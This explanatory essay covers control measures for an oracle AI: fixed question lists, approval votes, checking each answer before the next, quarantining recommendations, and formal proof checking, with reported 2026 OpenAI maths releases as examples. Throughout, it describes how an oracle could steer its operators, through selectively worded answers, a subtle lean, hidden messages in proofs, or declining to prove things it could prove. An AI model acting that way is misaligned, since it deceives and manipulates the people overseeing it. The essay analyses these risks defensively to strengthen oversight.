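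## Does it help to fix the questions in advance and hold answers back?

An operator who asks ten yes/no questions, choosing each one after hearing the previous answer, could end up asking any of 1,023 different questions. She starts with one question, whose answer leads to one of two second questions, then one of four third questions, and so on up to 512 possible tenth questions:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

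The answers determine which ten questions she asks, so an oracle that can influence the answers can also influence what the office investigates. If she fixes the list beforehand, the oracle's answers can't affect which questions she asks.

A truthful oracle has less influence, because the facts settle most of its answers. If the facts leave only three of the first nine answers open, it can choose among at most eight of the 512 possible tenth questions. But one open answer may be enough to steer the operator away from an important problem. She might begin by asking whether staffing is the most urgent problem. If staffing and oxygen are equally urgent, either answer is defensible, and after a "yes" she may ask the other nine questions about nurses and none about oxygen.

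The office could compromise by asking questions in rounds, with a fixed list for each round.

| Arrangement | Questions she might ask | Different series the answers could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list of ten | 10 | 1 |
| Two rounds of five | 165 | 32 |
| Five rounds of two | 682 | 256 |
| One question at a time | 1,023 | 512 |

With two rounds of five questions, the operator could write every possible second round in advance, and a reviewer could read all 165 questions before the oracle answered any. The oracle's first five answers would still affect which second round the operator used, but the reviewer would already have approved every option.

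### Publishing the questions and voting on them

Researchers working on oracle AI in 2012 proposed publishing the list of questions beforehand and requiring a supermajority vote to approve it. They also recommended preferring questions whose answers people can check, understand and reverse.

A simple calculation suggests that discussion before the vote matters more than the size of the majority required. If each member of a nine-person panel has an independent 30% chance of noticing a danger in the list, and votes against the list only if they notice it, a simple majority rule would block the list 10% of the time and a two-thirds rule 27% of the time. But there is a 96% chance that at least one member notices the danger. Publishing the list before the vote gives that person time to convince the others and lets outsiders raise objections. However, the oxygen supplier would learn that the office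 had doubts about it, and a list of questions about dangerous viruses could give an attacker ideas.

The health office can check a forecast of January admissions at the end of January. It can reverse a decision to move 200 beds more easily than a decision to cancel a contract. But a series of reversible decisions can have an irreversible result. If the office keeps moving beds out of surgery, surgeons may leave for other hospitals, and returning the beds won't bring those surgeons back.

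### The cost of giving up follow-up questions

Research usually depends on follow-up questions, so a fixed list may have to be much longer. Suppose the office needs between 1 and 1,024 extra beds, and the oracle can only say whether the number is above a given threshold. The operator can find the exact number with ten questions by halving the range after each answer. A fixed list would need all 1,023 thresholds to guarantee the same result. Ten evenly spaced thresholds would narrow the answer only to a range of about 93 beds.

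The office at least knows the thresholds in advance. But if the oracle reports an unexpected side effect of a vaccine, the most important next question may be one that nobody could have put on the list.

A fixed list of questions also leaves the oracle free to choose which facts to mention and how to word them. And if last winter's answers affected this winter's list, the oracle indirectly influenced the questions.

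### Checking each answer before asking the next question

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend breaking a problem into small questions and independently verifying each answer before asking the next question. When two low-bandwidth oracles each supply half of a ten-bit answer, the operators should run the first oracle, check its half, give it its reward and shut it down before starting the second.

This order removes the first oracle's reason to help write a dangerous message. Its reward is final before the second half of the message is written, so it gains nothing from the complete message's effects, and it loses reward if its own half is wrong.

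The operators can check half an answer only if they divide the question so that each half has a meaning of its own. The first five bits of a valve's catalogue number mean little by themselves, but the engineers could renumber the 1,024 designs so that the first five bits specify the valve's body and the last five its seal. They could then test the recommended body before asking about the seal. This works only if the same body is best with every seal.

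Other questions are hard to check even afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which research project is most likely to succeed. If the operators funded only the recommended project, they would have nothing to compare it with, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding one chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. An oracle that guessed would beat the random project about half the time, so it would win five comparisons in a row about 3% of the time. If each comparison took three years, five in sequence would take 15 years.

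The rule doesn't protect the office from correct answers that are harmful together, such as the twenty facts about the oxygen supplier or two sound components that become dangerous when someone connects them.

It also conflicts with the counterfactual oracle, whose operators have to ask related questions together before reading any answers, so a fixed list suits that design better.

### Five answers in quarantine

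Quarantine means holding an answer back from use until people have finished certain checks or a set time has passed. People outside the project can test the answer during the delay, and the office can then try it in one hospital before releasing it to the rest. The office can also release answers in batches.

Suppose the health office has five recommendations from the oracle by 1 July. Engineers from outside the project test each batch for two weeks, one hospital tries it for four weeks, and then all the hospitals adopt it.

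| Recommendation | Testing begins | All hospitals adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep all spare oxygen cylinders in one depot | 1 July | 12 August |
| 2. Refill the depot every ten days instead of every three | 1 July | 12 August |
| 3. Supply patients at home from the same depot | 12 August | 23 September |
| 4. Replace the wards' oxygen tanks with electric machines | 12 August | 23 September |
| 5. Use the backup generators' spare capacity to heat extra wards | 23 September | 4 November |

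The engineers will probably approve the fifth recommendation if they judge it by itself. The hospitals' original plans show that the generators have spare capacity, because the old oxygen tanks needed no electricity. But the machines from the fourth recommendation now need that capacity during a power cut. If the extra wards are using the capacity for heating, the machines may stop and the hospitals will need cylinders. All the cylinders are in one depot, which also supplies patients at home and may not have had a delivery for nine days.

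The trial in one hospital is unlikely to reveal the problem. If a hospital has a power cut about once every two years, a four-week trial has about a 4% chance of including one. Doubling the trial's length would raise the chance to about 7%.

The engineers can find the problem before release if they check the fifth recommendation against everything the office has already adopted. They would ask how the hospitals would cope with a power cut as they are now. This is the assembly test, run before each release instead of at the end of the series. Quarantine makes the test possible, but a longer delay does not help if the engineers keep using the old plans.

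Releasing the recommendations in batches leaves fewer combinations to check. If every hospital could adopt any of the five recommendations in any order, there would be 31 combinations. With this timetable there are only three, one after each batch. But batches can also separate a recommendation from the precaution that makes it safe. If the oracle had advised the hospitals to buy larger generators for the oxygen machines, releasing the recommendation for the machines first would leave patients at risk until the next batch.

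### Holding back a whole series

Quarantine can also help against steering. When an operator reads answers as they arrive, a 60/40 lean usually changes her decision long before a reviewer has the 214 answers needed to detect it. If the office asks 214 questions from a fixed list and withholds the answers from her until the reviewer has tested them all, the reviewer can usually catch the lean before it affects her decision. The reviewer still needs to know what an even-handed set of answers would look like.

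Delaying only the operator's decision would help less. Persuasion fades with time, so a waiting period might weaken the oracle's influence on her. But she would probably reread the answers before deciding, which could restore much of the effect.

Some answers lose their value when they are held back. A forecast of January admissions is no use to planners in February, and an emergency may not allow any delay. But if an organisation makes exceptions for urgent answers, the oracle has a reason to make its answers sound urgent. The organisation can avoid this by deciding which questions are urgent before the oracle answers them.

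### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs are the best case for checking answers before release. In a language such as Lean, a proof starts from fixed axioms, and a program checks that every step follows the rules. The check doesn't require understanding why the proof works, and persuasive writing can't get an invalid step through it. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) recommend combining software that does mathematical calculations with software that checks proofs. They warn that a more general AI could exploit flaws in a mathematical system to give answers that are hard to verify and that serve plans the user can't see.

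On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased internal model. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could have problems. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026).

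Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so people asked the model few follow-up questions. Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well because mathematicians have already written down many precise open problems. A health office that is still working out what its problems are couldn't easily do the same.

Lean can check that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it matches the written argument. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lean had confirmed the code, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

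### What a proof checker leaves open

Checking a set of proofs doesn't show why someone chose to publish those particular results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the 722 manuscripts as those OpenAI considered significant enough to publish. That is an ordinary reason for selecting papers, but readers can't find it in the proofs and have to learn it from OpenAI. Someone reviewing an oracle would likewise need the full list of questions, including those it failed to answer, to judge how it or its operators selected the results.

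The checker also doesn't check what several results make possible together. One theorem might show that a certain puzzle can be solved quickly, and another that anyone who can solve it quickly can break a particular code. Both proofs could be correct, and the checker would accept each one separately, on different days.

The consequences of a single result can also take time to work out. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. According to Hindustan Times, this has implications for fields from computational biology to database management. Experts have to work these out separately from checking the proof.

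Formal proofs make it easier to compare a new result with earlier ones. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends connected, curated collections of mathematics and formal libraries guided by subject experts. If a reviewer wrote "this code can be broken quickly" as a formal statement, software could search such a library for a proof of it after each new result. Failing to find a proof wouldn't show that none exists, and the software could search only for dangers that reviewers had thought to write down.

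### Open release or a closed committee

OpenAI held another result back for review. Its model produced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists. According to Hindustan Times, the committee said that before the proof is released, it "would like to be convinced that it is correct". Many mathematicians have criticised this kind of secrecy because it makes mistakes more likely. A closed committee keeps an unchecked result out of use, but it greatly reduces the number of people who might find an error.

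Releasing everything at once has the opposite problem. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes the use of AI in mathematical research, objected to OpenAI's publishing over 700 files together. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, contained only ten results. If specialists could review ten manuscripts a week, 722 would take them about 72 weeks. Smaller batches wouldn't speed up the reviewing, but they could stop people from relying on unreviewed results.

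Prompt publication is often the better choice for mathematics, because an error in a paper usually does little harm before someone corrects it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI had urged AI companies to publish results promptly. An undetected error in the design of a vaccine or a chemical plant could kill people, so a closed review is easier to justify in those cases.

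An office that needs to know only whether a statement is true could hold back the proof permanently. Its operators would write the statement themselves, and software would check the oracle's proof, delete it and report only "proved" or "not proved". If the software had no bugs, the oracle couldn't get a false statement accepted or hide a message in the wording of the proof, and each answer would carry at most one bit. The oracle could still steer the office by choosing not to prove some statements that it could prove.

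Deleting the proofs would also stop people from learning from them. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the guidelines from the panel that advised OpenAI, treats human understanding as essential to mathematics. That understanding is also useful here, because a mathematician who has read two proofs is more likely to notice what someone could do with both.
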